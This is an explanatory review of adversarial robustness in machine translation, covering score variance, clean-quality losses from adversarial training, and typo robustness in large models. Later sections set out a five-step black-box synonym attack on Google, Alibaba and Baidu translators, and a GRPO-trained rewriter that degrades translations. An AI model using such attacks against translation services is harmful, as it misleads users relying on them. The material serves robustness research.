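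Training the same model twice gives different scores because training involves random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the sentences. *SimulS2ST-Omni* (2026), which presents a speech-to-speech translation system, reports scores over three random seeds, with standard deviations from 0.19 to 0.68 BLEU depending on the setting. With a standard deviation of 0.19, two runs of the same model will differ by more than 0.5 points about one time in twenty. With a standard deviation of 0.68, they will differ by more than 1.9 points equally often. Averaging five runs of each model lowers these thresholds to about 0.2 and 0.8. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) finds similar variation in chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts words, and concludes that a difference of about one point between single runs cannot be interpreted.

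The choice of test sentences also affects the scores. Researchers usually check for this with the paired bootstrap test, which draws 1,000 new test sets of the same size from the original sentences, allowing repeats, scores both systems on each, and counts how often the better system stays ahead. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) give an extreme example in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*. They replaced one sentence in a system's output with a single token repeated 10,000 times, and BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7. The test found no significant difference, because about 37 percent of the draws leave out the altered sentence.

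Few researchers run significance tests. Marie and colleagues examined 769 translation papers from 2010 to 2020. The share with significance tests peaked at 65 percent in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016, shortly before most of the experiments on adversarial training. Across the whole period, 74 percent of the papers relied on BLEU alone.

Even a real difference in BLEU may not matter to readers. In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) compared 6,530 pairs of translation systems and checked how often human raters preferred the system with the higher automatic score.

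| Agreement with human raters | Difference in BLEU | Difference in chrF |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (chance) | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 65% | 1.06 | 0.76 |
| 80% | 2.34 | 1.63 |
| 85% | 3.35 | 2.12 |
| 90% | never reached | 3.05 |

These figures combine related and unrelated systems. When one system was an improved version of the other, a difference of 2 BLEU matched the raters' judgments about 90 percent of the time, compared with about 55 percent for unrelated systems. An adversarially trained model and its baseline are closely related, so BLEU is more reliable here than the table suggests, though still not fully reliable. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) found that people judged about a quarter of system pairs with scores 3 to 5 points apart to be of similar quality.

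When a model is compared with its own baseline, a change of less than half a point is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, and a change of one or two points needs support from repeated runs or agreement across several languages. By that standard, the losses Tan and colleagues report are probably real.

### Four possible causes of a loss

The simplest cause of lost clean translation quality is too little clean text in training. In *Robust Neural Machine Translation for Clean and Noisy Speech Transcripts* (2019), a model fine-tuned on clean transcripts alone scored 30.3 BLEU on clean input and 22.3 on noisy input, while one fine-tuned on a mixture of clean and noisy transcripts scored 30.1 and 24.0. The gain on noisy input was statistically significant, and the loss on clean input was negligible. The noise consisted of ordinary errors rather than ones chosen by an attacker. The paper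 warns that noisy data can harm a model unless it is balanced with clean data.

Another cause of the loss is that reference translations no longer match their source sentences. *Beyond Noise* (2021) altered French-English training pairs so that the two sides no longer meant quite the same thing. In averages over three runs, every kind of alteration lowered translation quality, and word substitution lowered it most. The substitutions did not come from an attack, so attack strength can't explain the harm. This supports Michel and colleagues' explanation of why training on unconstrained word substitutions lowered quality on clean text.

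Training against a strong attack can also lower clean quality by itself, although the clearest example comes from a system that does not translate. In *Where to Defend?*, Slim, Tajeddine and colleagues (2026) studied a network that encodes a sentence as a radio signal, sends it over a noisy channel and reconstructs the same sentence. Their attacks shift the network's internal vectors, and their training gives clean and attacked examples equal weight. The table gives approximate BLEU-1 scores, multiplied by 100, for text from the European Parliament. BLEU-1 counts only matching single words.

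| Where the attack shifts the vectors | Under attack, before training | Under attack, after training | Clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 71 | 85 | 8.6 |
| Encoder output | 10 | 64 | 26 |

Training against the more damaging attack lowered performance on clean text three times as much, even though half of the training loss came from clean sentences. Most of the figures are averages over only two seeds, but the differences are far too large for that to matter. The size of the drop probably doesn't carry over to translation, where an attacker edits text and cannot shift vectors inside the network.

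Limited capacity may also contribute, since a model that must handle both clean and attacked text has more to learn. In image recognition, *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found that larger networks achieved higher certified accuracy, the share of images on which no attack of a given size can succeed. Translation research offers only hints of a similar effect, such as AdvGen's larger gain on clean English-German text with the bigger of two transformers. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether larger translation models lose less clean translation quality.

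### Fine-tuning on attacked speech

Issam and colleagues made the most recent measurements of the cost, in speech translation. Their attack, adapted from MORPHEUS, searches for the inflections of the written transcript that most damage the text-translation part of the model, then uses a speech synthesiser to turn the altered transcript into audio. It discards inflections that sound the same as the original because they would not affect a speech model.

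All the attacks, for both the test set and the 50,000 training examples, were generated before fine-tuning, so a new attack against the fine-tuned models might do more damage.

The table compares two ways of fine-tuning. One continues training an ordinary model on attacked speech. The other, the paper's own method, starts from a model that aligns speech with text and inserts attacked written words into clean speech. The averages cover translation from English into German, Catalan and Arabic, and from French into English.

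| Model | English-German, original | English-German, attacked | Average, original | Average, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.4 | 14.4 | 23.2 | 16.9 |
| Ordinary, fine-tuned on attacked speech | 18.2 | 19.9 | 19.7 | 21.6 |
| Aligned base model | 20.8 | 14.4 | 22.9 | 17.2 |
| Aligned, fine-tuned with attacked text | 20.3 | 17.6 | 22.3 | 20.3 |

Fine-tuning on attacked speech gained 4.8 points under attack and lost 3.5 on the original test. (The paper reports a loss of 3.6, but the difference between its scores is 3.5.) Issam and colleagues report no repeated runs or significance tests, but all four language pairs lost between 2.7 and 4.5 points, which is unlikely to be chance.

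The synthetic voice explains only a small part of the loss on the original test, which uses recordings of real people, because the fine-tuned model also lost between 2.2 and 4.0 points on unaltered sentences read by the same synthesiser. Two more likely causes are that the model was fine-tuned only on attacked examples and that changing a word's tense or number can make the reference translation wrong.

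In the table, the fine-tuned English-German model scores higher under attack (19.9) than on the original test (18.2) because the attacked sentences use a synthetic voice, which is easier to translate than the real recordings. It is fairer to compare attacked and unaltered sentences in the same voice. In that comparison, the attack lowered the ordinary model's score from 25.3 to 14.4, and the fine-tuned model's only from 22.5 to 19.9.

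Under attack, the method that uses attacked text scored 3.4 points higher than the ordinary model. On the original test, it scored 0.6 points lower than its own base model, which was already worse than the ordinary model in the three pairs with English as the source. Compared with the ordinary model on that test, it lost 1.1 to 1.6 points in those pairs and gained 0.4 in French-English, for an average loss of 0.9.

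That is still much less than 3.5, but the comparison isn't quite fair to fine-tuning on attacked speech. The text method also trained on clean speech and clean text during fine-tuning, while the speech method trained only on attacked speech. A model fine-tuned on both clean and attacked speech might also have lost much less, but Issam and colleagues don't report one.

They repeated the experiment with a translation component that started from NLLB, a multilingual model with much more training. The average loss from fine-tuning on attacked speech fell from 3.5 to 2.5 points. With the text method, the loss compared with the ordinary model fell from 0.9 to 0.2 points, while the gain under attack rose from 3.4 to 4.4. This would fit the capacity explanation, but NLLB's better training could also explain it, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

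### Trading one score for the other

The text method has a setting that controls the balance between clean quality and robustness. Its loss during fine-tuning is

$$L=L_{\text{speech}}+L_{\text{text}}+L_{\text{attacked}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{KL}}$$

The first two terms are the ordinary translation losses on clean speech and clean text. The third is the loss on speech with attacked words inserted, and the last is the consistency term.

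As Issam and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 1 to 10, BLEU rose under attack and fell on the original test set. The gain in robustness levelled off after 8, so there is little reason to go higher. They used a value of 5 in their main experiments. Even at its best, the method was less robust than fine-tuning on attacked speech. They suggest that the model still represents speech and text somewhat differently, which limits what it can learn about one from the other.

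Part of the trade-off comes from how the losses are weighted. The two clean losses have half of the total weight at $\lambda=1$, a quarter at $\lambda=5$, and only 15 percent at $\lambda=10$. Raising $\lambda$ therefore has much the same effect as raising the mixing weight $\alpha$. Issam and colleagues mention this, but they also describe the result as an example of a documented conflict between robustness and accuracy. If that conflict is unavoidable, better weights can reduce the drop in clean translation quality but can't eliminate it.

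### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) make the case for an unavoidable conflict between robustness and accuracy in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Their proof uses nearly the same toy task as Tramèr and Boneh's, with an attacker who can make all the weak features point to the wrong label. The strong feature is right 95 percent of the time and the weak ones together are right more than 99 percent of the time, so an ordinary classifier relies on the weak ones.

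Suppose a classifier is 99 percent accurate on clean data, and the strong feature is wrong in 5 of every 100 clean examples. The classifier can get at most one of those 5 wrong, so when the strong and weak features disagree, it must follow the weak ones at least 80 percent of the time. If an attacker makes the features disagree in the other 95 examples, the classifier follows the strong feature in at most 20 percent of them, so it gets at most 19 right.

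In general, if the strong feature is right with probability $p$ and the classifier's error rate on clean data is at most $\delta$, then

$$\text{accuracy under attack}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p=0.95$, a classifier that is 96 percent accurate on clean data can reach at most 76 percent under attack. One that uses only the strong feature gets 95 percent on both clean and attacked data. More training data can't help, because an attacked example looks exactly like a clean example with the opposite label.

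Whether the argument applies to translation depends on that last condition. The argument fits attacks that replace one real word with another. If an attacker changes "struck" to "strikes", the result looks like an ordinary sentence with a different correct translation. A model can resist this attack by relying less on verb endings, but it needs those endings to get the tense right in clean text. The argument fits misspellings much less well. "Hazs" is not a German word, so a model can learn to treat it as "Haus" without changing how it translates any correctly spelt word.

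The results roughly follow this division. Training on altered inflections lowered clean translation quality by roughly three points in both Tan's and Issam's experiments, while Ebrahimi and colleagues' white-box training on misspellings lowered it by less than one. But both inflection experiments used mostly or entirely attacked examples for training, which could explain the difference even if robustness and clean quality don't inevitably conflict.

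In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that accuracy and robustness need not conflict, even for images. When pixel brightness in the CIFAR10 photographs is scaled from 0 to 1, every test image differs from every training image of another class by at least 0.22 in some pixel. The usual attack changes each pixel by at most 0.031. They proved that if the classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and resists every change of up to $r$. An image changed by up to $r$ is still at least as close to its own class as to any other, so the classifier can choose the nearest class.

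The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not that training will find it. Yang and colleagues blame current training methods for the loss of accuracy. Robust networks did much better on their training images than on new ones, and adding dropout, a standard regulariser, to two of the methods improved both clean and robust accuracy.

Some words, such as "Nacht" and "nackt", differ by only one letter, and an attacker can turn either into "nacxt". Without context, no model can tell which word the writer meant. This limits how robust a model can be, but it doesn't lower translation quality on clean text as long as the attack never produces real words. Ebrahimi and colleagues' rule against real words removes the main reason to expect an unavoidable loss.

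### Why clean quality sometimes rises

Tsipras and colleagues also found that, with few training images, adversarially trained classifiers were more accurate on clean images than ordinary classifiers, especially for handwritten digits. As the training set grew, this advantage shrank and then became a loss. Mixing clean images into each batch did not remove the loss. The attack acts as a regulariser, which helps most when there are few examples.

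Other work on images disagrees about whether more data reduces the loss. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) attributes the loss to too few samples and finds that additional unlabelled data is enough to reduce it. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) concludes that more data can help or hurt.

In translation, the best-controlled evidence of a gain comes from Sato and colleagues. They trained on about 190,000 German-English and 208,000 French-English sentence pairs and averaged every score over five models. Their most successful method was virtual adversarial training, which shifts the embeddings in the direction that most changes the model's predictions, then trains the model to make the same predictions with and without the shift. The table gives BLEU on clean text from one of their two test sets.

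| Training | German-English | French-English | English-German | English-French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.22 | 38.87 | 29.15 | 40.43 |
| Virtual adversarial | 35.06 | 40.09 | 30.13 | 41.13 |
| Back-translation | 35.44 | 40.44 | 30.73 | 41.74 |
| Back-translation and virtual adversarial | 36.43 | 41.29 | 31.99 | 43.41 |

Across both test sets, virtual adversarial training raised scores by 0.7 to 1.2 points without back-translation and by 0.9 to 1.7 points with it. Some of the gains are small, but scores rose in all sixteen comparisons, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

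The method did better than ordinary adversarial training, which uses the reference to compute the shift. Sato and colleagues suggest that this shift can reveal the correct answer and cause the model to overfit. Ordinary adversarial training on the source side alone raised an LSTM's score on the English-German test from 27.73 to 28.73 but did not improve a transformer's. None of these experiments included an attack on the trained model, so they are evidence only about regularisation.

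The gain grew slightly when back-translation added training text, though it should have shrunk if scarce data were the whole explanation. This may be because machine-translated source sentences contain errors, which could make regularisation more useful. AdvGen also raised clean BLEU with 4.5 million sentence pairs, so gains are not confined to tiny training sets.

The type of attack seems to matter at least as much as the amount of data. Michel and colleagues also used a similar amount of TED talk data, and their unconstrained attack lowered clean scores when used in training, while misspellings hardly changed them. Training on real noisy text with correct translations can even raise clean scores. *Improving Neural Machine Translation Robustness via Data Augmentation* (2019) fine-tuned French-English models on 19,000 and 36,000 real noisy sentences with human translations. BLEU rose by about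 6 points on similar noisy text. It also rose on clean text, perhaps partly because the models had new sentences to learn from.

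## Do current translation models still need adversarial training?

Most models in the preceding experiments were trained from scratch on about 100,000 to 5 million sentence pairs. Developers now usually start from much larger models already trained on text in many languages. These models handle random typos far better, which leaves fewer errors for adversarial training to correct. There is less evidence on deliberate attacks, and it is harder to interpret.

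### Random typos

Peters and Martins compared four systems on FLORES-200, a multilingual test set. OPUS-MT is a family of small models that each translate one language pair. NLLB covers 202 languages. TowerInstruct is a language model built from Llama 2 and tuned for translation, and GPT-3.5 is an older closed model from OpenAI.

They put typos in 10 to 100 percent of the source words by swapping two adjacent letters, dropping a letter, doubling one, or replacing one with another next to it on the keyboard. They scored the translations with COMET, here on a scale of 0 to 100, and fitted a straight line to the decline in score as the share of misspelt words grew. The slope estimates how many points a model loses when every word has a typo. These are the results for English to French.

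| Model | Parameters | Clean COMET | Loss, swapped | Loss, dropped | Loss, doubled | Loss, keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 0.2 billion | 87.7 | 71.0 | 64.3 | 47.4 | 73.4 |
| NLLB | 3.3 billion | 88.1 | 21.8 | 21.6 | 3.6 | 25.1 |
| TowerInstruct | 7 billion | 88.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 2.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | unknown | 88.8 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 8.2 |

On clean text, the four systems scored within about a point of each other, but on misspelt text OPUS-MT's scores fell sharply while GPT-3.5's barely fell. OPUS-MT did worst in all eight translation directions and on all four kinds of typo. The one large drop for GPT-3.5 was in Korean-to-English translation, where swapped letters lowered its score by 20.9 points, compared with at most 6.8 in any other direction.

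The larger systems were also more robust on real social media posts, mostly from Twitter, that people had cleaned up by hand. About 7 percent of the words in the English posts were noisy. Translating the raw posts into German instead of the cleaned ones lowered estimated quality by 6.5 points for OPUS-MT, 2.7 for NLLB, 1.7 for TowerInstruct and 1.2 for GPT-3.5. (The posts have no reference translations, so a neural model estimated the quality from the source and the output.)

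None of the three open systems had any training designed to make it robust. GPT-3.5 has the best result in the table, but its training is undisclosed, so that result may not come from scale alone.

### Size or training data?

Model size alone does not explain the differences in the table. Peters and Martins found that M2M-100, a multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters, lost nearly as much to swapped letters as OPUS-MT. An NLLB model about the size of M2M-100 did almost as well as the 3.3-billion-parameter version. Peters and Martins do not settle what caused the difference between the two similarly sized models.

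Training data is one possible explanation. Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, tested nine models on misspellings, most of them from Wikipedia's edit history. The models' average drop in performance ranged from 2.3 to 4.3 percentage points. An mT5 model with 300 million parameters lost 2.5 points, while BLOOM, with 7 billion, lost 4.3. The researchers attribute this mainly to mT5's much larger training set, which probably contained many misspellings, and partly to BLOOM's lack of an encoder. However, none of their three tasks was translation.

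The same caution applies to the most quoted figures on typos and language models. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* simulates human typing errors using each language's keyboard layout. With typos in 10 percent of the words, scores fell by 9.9 percent for the smallest Gemma model (1 billion parameters) and 3.7 percent for the largest (12 billion). These figures are averages over five tasks, only one of which is translation. The others are logical inference, reading comprehension, exam questions and school mathematics, which was especially sensitive to typos. The losses also did not consistently shrink with model size for Qwen, whose small, medium and large models lost 5.7, 8.2 and 5.7 percent.

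The paper reports translation-only scores for a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. As the typo rate rose from 10 to 70 percent, the model's score fell by 16 percent with realistic typos and by 32 percent with typos not based on the keyboard layout. The realistic typos are also milder because they never change numbers or the first letter of a word, though a misread number could be among the worst errors in translation.

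Gemma models also translated misspelt text better from English than into English. TowerInstruct showed the same pattern on swapped letters, losing 18.7 points from English to French and 27.6 from French to English. Language models usually train on more English than any other language, so differences in training data could explain this pattern.

Models trained at large scale can still benefit from noisy examples. *Beyond Clean Text* (2026) tested event detection in Bangla text and found that noise hurt the performance of language models less than that of smaller encoder models. Adding speech-recognition errors to the training data still helped both kinds. For one encoder model, it cut the average drop in performance from 14.6 to 7.9 points.

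### Correcting the source first

Running a spelling corrector before translation leaves the translation model unchanged, so it also works with closed systems. Peters and Martins tried two correctors for English, JamSpell and a fine-tuned mT5 model with 1.2 billion parameters. JamSpell is fast and looks at three words at a time, while the mT5 model is much slower but uses more context.

When at least half of the words had typos, the mT5 corrector raised OPUS-MT's COMET score by more than 40 points. It helped NLLB and TowerInstruct less and slightly worsened GPT-3.5's translations. A model that already handles misspellings gains little from correction, and the corrector sometimes introduces errors. On clean text, such errors were rare enough that the JamSpell corrector lowered scores by less than half a point and mT5 by at most 0.11.

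Correction failed on Reddit posts. Only about 2 percent of the English words in them are misspelt, and both correctors were trained on other kinds of text. The table shows how correction changed COMET scores for English-to-French translation.

| | OPUS-MT | NLLB | TowerInstruct | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JamSpell | −1.09 | −1.11 | −1.48 | −1.65 |
| mT5 | −1.10 | −1.32 | −1.31 | −1.17 |
| Best of uncorrected, JamSpell and mT5 for each sentence | +1.14 | +0.91 | +0.94 | +0.83 |
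| Fine-tuned on similar posts, no correction | +1.86 | +1.65 | – | – |

Choosing the best of the three versions of each sentence requires the reference translation, so it can't be used in practice, but it does show that correction helps some sentences. With TowerInstruct, the mT5 corrector improved 29 percent of the translations and harmed 35 percent. Even a perfect choice for every sentence would have gained less than fine-tuning on real posts.

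Correction is therefore worthwhile when the translation model is small and the text has many typos. It is a poor choice for informal text with few misspellings, because a corrector is likely to change words that were not wrong.

### Attacks on commercial translators

Robustness to random typos is weak evidence of robustness to deliberate attacks. In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) attacked Google Translate, Alibaba's translation service and Baidu Translate. They could see only the translations, and they changed the input only by replacing words with synonyms.

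They adapted the attack from one on classifiers, which works as follows.

1. Send the target system 50 texts and record its outputs.
2. Convert the texts and outputs to vectors and sort them into three clusters.
3. Train a substitute model, which the attacker controls, to predict a text's cluster.
4. For the sentence under attack, find the cluster furthest from it in meaning, and rank its words by how much deleting each one raises the substitute's probability for that cluster.
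5. Replace the top-ranked words one after another, each time with the synonym that raises this probability most. Stop when the substitute changes its prediction or when the sentence's similarity to the original falls to a set threshold.

The attacker then sends the target either the best altered sentence or the best five. The table gives the relative fall in BLEU, where 0 means no damage and 1 means a BLEU score of zero.

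| | Google | Alibaba | Baidu |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-French, one query | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| English-French, five queries | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| English-Chinese, one query | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| English-Chinese, five queries | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

A relative fall of 0.64 would take a BLEU score of 30 down to about 11. The abstract gives 0.64 as the margin over earlier attacks, but in the results it is the fall in BLEU. An older attack, PROTES, caused the same fall in Alibaba's system and a larger one in Baidu's (0.68), but it needed about 40 queries per sentence and changed the sentences much more.

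Wang and colleagues checked meaning by automatically comparing vector representations of the original and altered sentences, and they report no human check. In the translation test, the average similarity was between 0.86 and 0.88, where 1 means identical vectors. The attack uses a similarity threshold, but it stops only after a replacement has reached or crossed it, so the threshold does not guarantee much. In the classification experiments the threshold was 0.94, well above the average similarity in the translation test.

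This makes the damage hard to judge, because BLEU also penalises faithful translations of the new words. A control with randomly chosen synonyms would show how much of the fall this explains, but the paper doesn't include one. The English-French results offer some indirect evidence of real mistranslation. Alibaba's system lost nearly twice as much as Google's, although the altered sentences were about equally similar to the originals. If both systems had translated the new words faithfully, their losses would probably have been similar.

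A spelling corrector doesn't help here because every word is spelt correctly. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the input first, but tested this only on classification. On Twitter messages labelled by emotion, it lowered the attack's success rate from 50 to 36 percent against GPT-4.1 and from 41 to 21 percent against GPT-4o. Paraphrasing before translation would also risk changing the meaning of the source text.

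### Rewriting whole sentences

Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, avoid outdated references by not using any. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to rewrite English sentences to make them harder to translate. The model proposes several rewrites of each sentence, and a reference-free version of COMET scores how well each translation matches its rewrite. Training makes the rewrites with the highest rewards more likely. The reward increases as the translation score falls, and it also favours correct grammar and similarity to the original in length and meaning.

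The average score for English to Italian fell from 0.63 to 0.48, on a scale of 0 to 1, and the rewrites had fewer grammatical errors than the originals. Instructing the untrained model to write difficult sentences did not lower the score (0.64). The trained model favoured idioms such as "dead set" and "the real deal". With more training, it constantly repeated "high stakes" and similar phrases, so the researchers used an earlier version.

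Human raters also judged the German translations of the rewrites to be substantially worse, even though German was not used in the training. This suggests that the rewriter learned to cause worse translations, not just lower scores from the scoring model.

Under attack, NLLB's score fell by 0.12 and that of a model from the OPUS-MT family fell by 0.16. On typos, the NLLB model that Peters and Martins tested usually lost less than a third as much as OPUS-MT. The comparison is rough, but whatever protects NLLB from misspellings seems to help much less with difficult phrasing.

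These rewrites are not quite adversarial examples in the usual sense, because the reward requires a similarity of only 0.70 or more, and Zogaj and colleagues say that faithfulness to the original is not an explicit aim. Some of the rewrites may simply be harder to translate, for humans as well as models.

### Adversarial training at this scale

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a large text translation model on attacks computed during training. Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025) came closest in *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, where they fine-tuned NLLB, M2M-100, mBART and OPUS-MT on parliamentary debates with one article, preposition or noun ending changed per sentence. They introduced these errors at random before training, rather than searching for the most harmful ones.

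A wrong article lowered NLLB's COMET score by 0.74 points before fine-tuning and by 0.01 afterwards. Wrong prepositions still lowered it by up to 0.29 points after fine-tuning. Training only on sentences with errors did not reduce quality on clean text. M2M-100 scored 77.51 on clean text after training on wrong prepositions and 77.14 after training on the correct versions. This fits the earlier results on the mixing weight, since a sentence with one wrong word still contains plenty of correct text.

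The models already corrected wrong words to some extent before fine-tuning. Issam and colleagues found that the encoder's representation of a wrong word generally moves towards that of the correct word, layer by layer. Fine-tuning made the models rely more on the attention components that produce this shift.

*Exposing the Cracks* (2025) fine-tunes language models that translate with the help of retrieved background information. Some training examples pair the correct translation with misleading information, so the model can learn to ignore that information. The source sentence is unchanged, so this is a defence against misleading background information rather than altered source text.

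On-the-fly training would be harder for such models than for the small ones of 2018 for three reasons, the first of which is size. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs over 90 times as much as the smallest OPUS-MT models, which have 74 million. A one-shot attack can then triple that computation, as it did for Ebrahimi and colleagues.

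Subword tokenization adds to the work of adversarial training. A keyboard typo in every English word raises the average number of tokens per word in TowerInstruct from 1.42 to 2.47, so a sentence attacked this way has about 74 percent more tokens. Because the number of tokens changes, the attacker must also adapt the gradient formula, as Park and colleagues did, or run the model on many candidates.

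Finally, users of a closed system cannot train it this way because they have no access to its gradients. The attacks by Wang and Zogaj need no gradients, but Zogaj's rewrites would need new reference translations before a model could train on them.

The computation alone is probably not prohibitive. Issam and colleagues fine-tuned for at most 5,000 steps of 64 sentences, or 320,000 sentences, and tripling a run of that length would take little compute compared with the original training. They also found that updating only the encoder gave about as much robustness as updating the whole model. A more likely reason for the lack of such experiments is that larger models removed the most visible problem, sensitivity to typos, without adversarial training.

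### Ordinary users and attackers

The case against adversarial training is strong for ordinary typing errors. The larger models lose little quality at realistic error rates, and fine-tuning with random noise can reduce that loss. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026), an overview of the subject, describes adding altered copies of the training examples as a protection against natural variation that needs few resources. Small models are the main exception, since OPUS-MT is still as fragile as its predecessors. Korean is another, and some languages that make up little of the training data may be too.

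Deliberate attacks are a better reason for a defence, because they still lower the scores of commercial systems with as little as one query. But part of that drop may be an artefact of BLEU, and Zogaj and colleagues attacked models released in 2020 and 2022, not the language models many people now translate with. It is also unclear whether adversarial training is the right remedy. In the earlier experiments it protected mainly against the kinds of edit used in training, and an attacker who can choose any synonym or rephrase the whole sentence has far more options than one limited to typos.
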